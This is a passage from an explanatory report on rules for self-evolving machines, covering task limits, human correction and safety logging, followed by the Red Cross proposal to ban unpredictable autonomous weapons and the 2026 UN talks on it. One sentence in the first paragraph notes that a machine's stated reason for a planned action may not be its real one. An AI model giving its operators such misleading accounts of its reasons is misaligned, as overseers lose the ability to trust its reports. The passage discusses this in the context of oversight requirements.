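Other requirements limit what the machine may do without requiring anyone to predict its every action. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. It must also enable software-based safety systems to record data about safety decisions and keep the data for a year, so that authorities can check compliance. Where relevant, the machine should show its operators what it is going to do and why, though the stated reason may not be the real one, as with a written plan.

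### The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to go further for weapons by banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting the rest. Its 2021 position describes unpredictable autonomous weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under this definition, a weapon would not be banned merely because nobody could predict its every movement, but a low failure rate would not be enough if nobody could explain its effects. States have not agreed to any such ban. At the review conference of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons in November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*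 (2026). The Red Cross regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once, as 163 states had urged in a UN committee the month before. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Under the convention's consensus rule, a single objection can block a decision.
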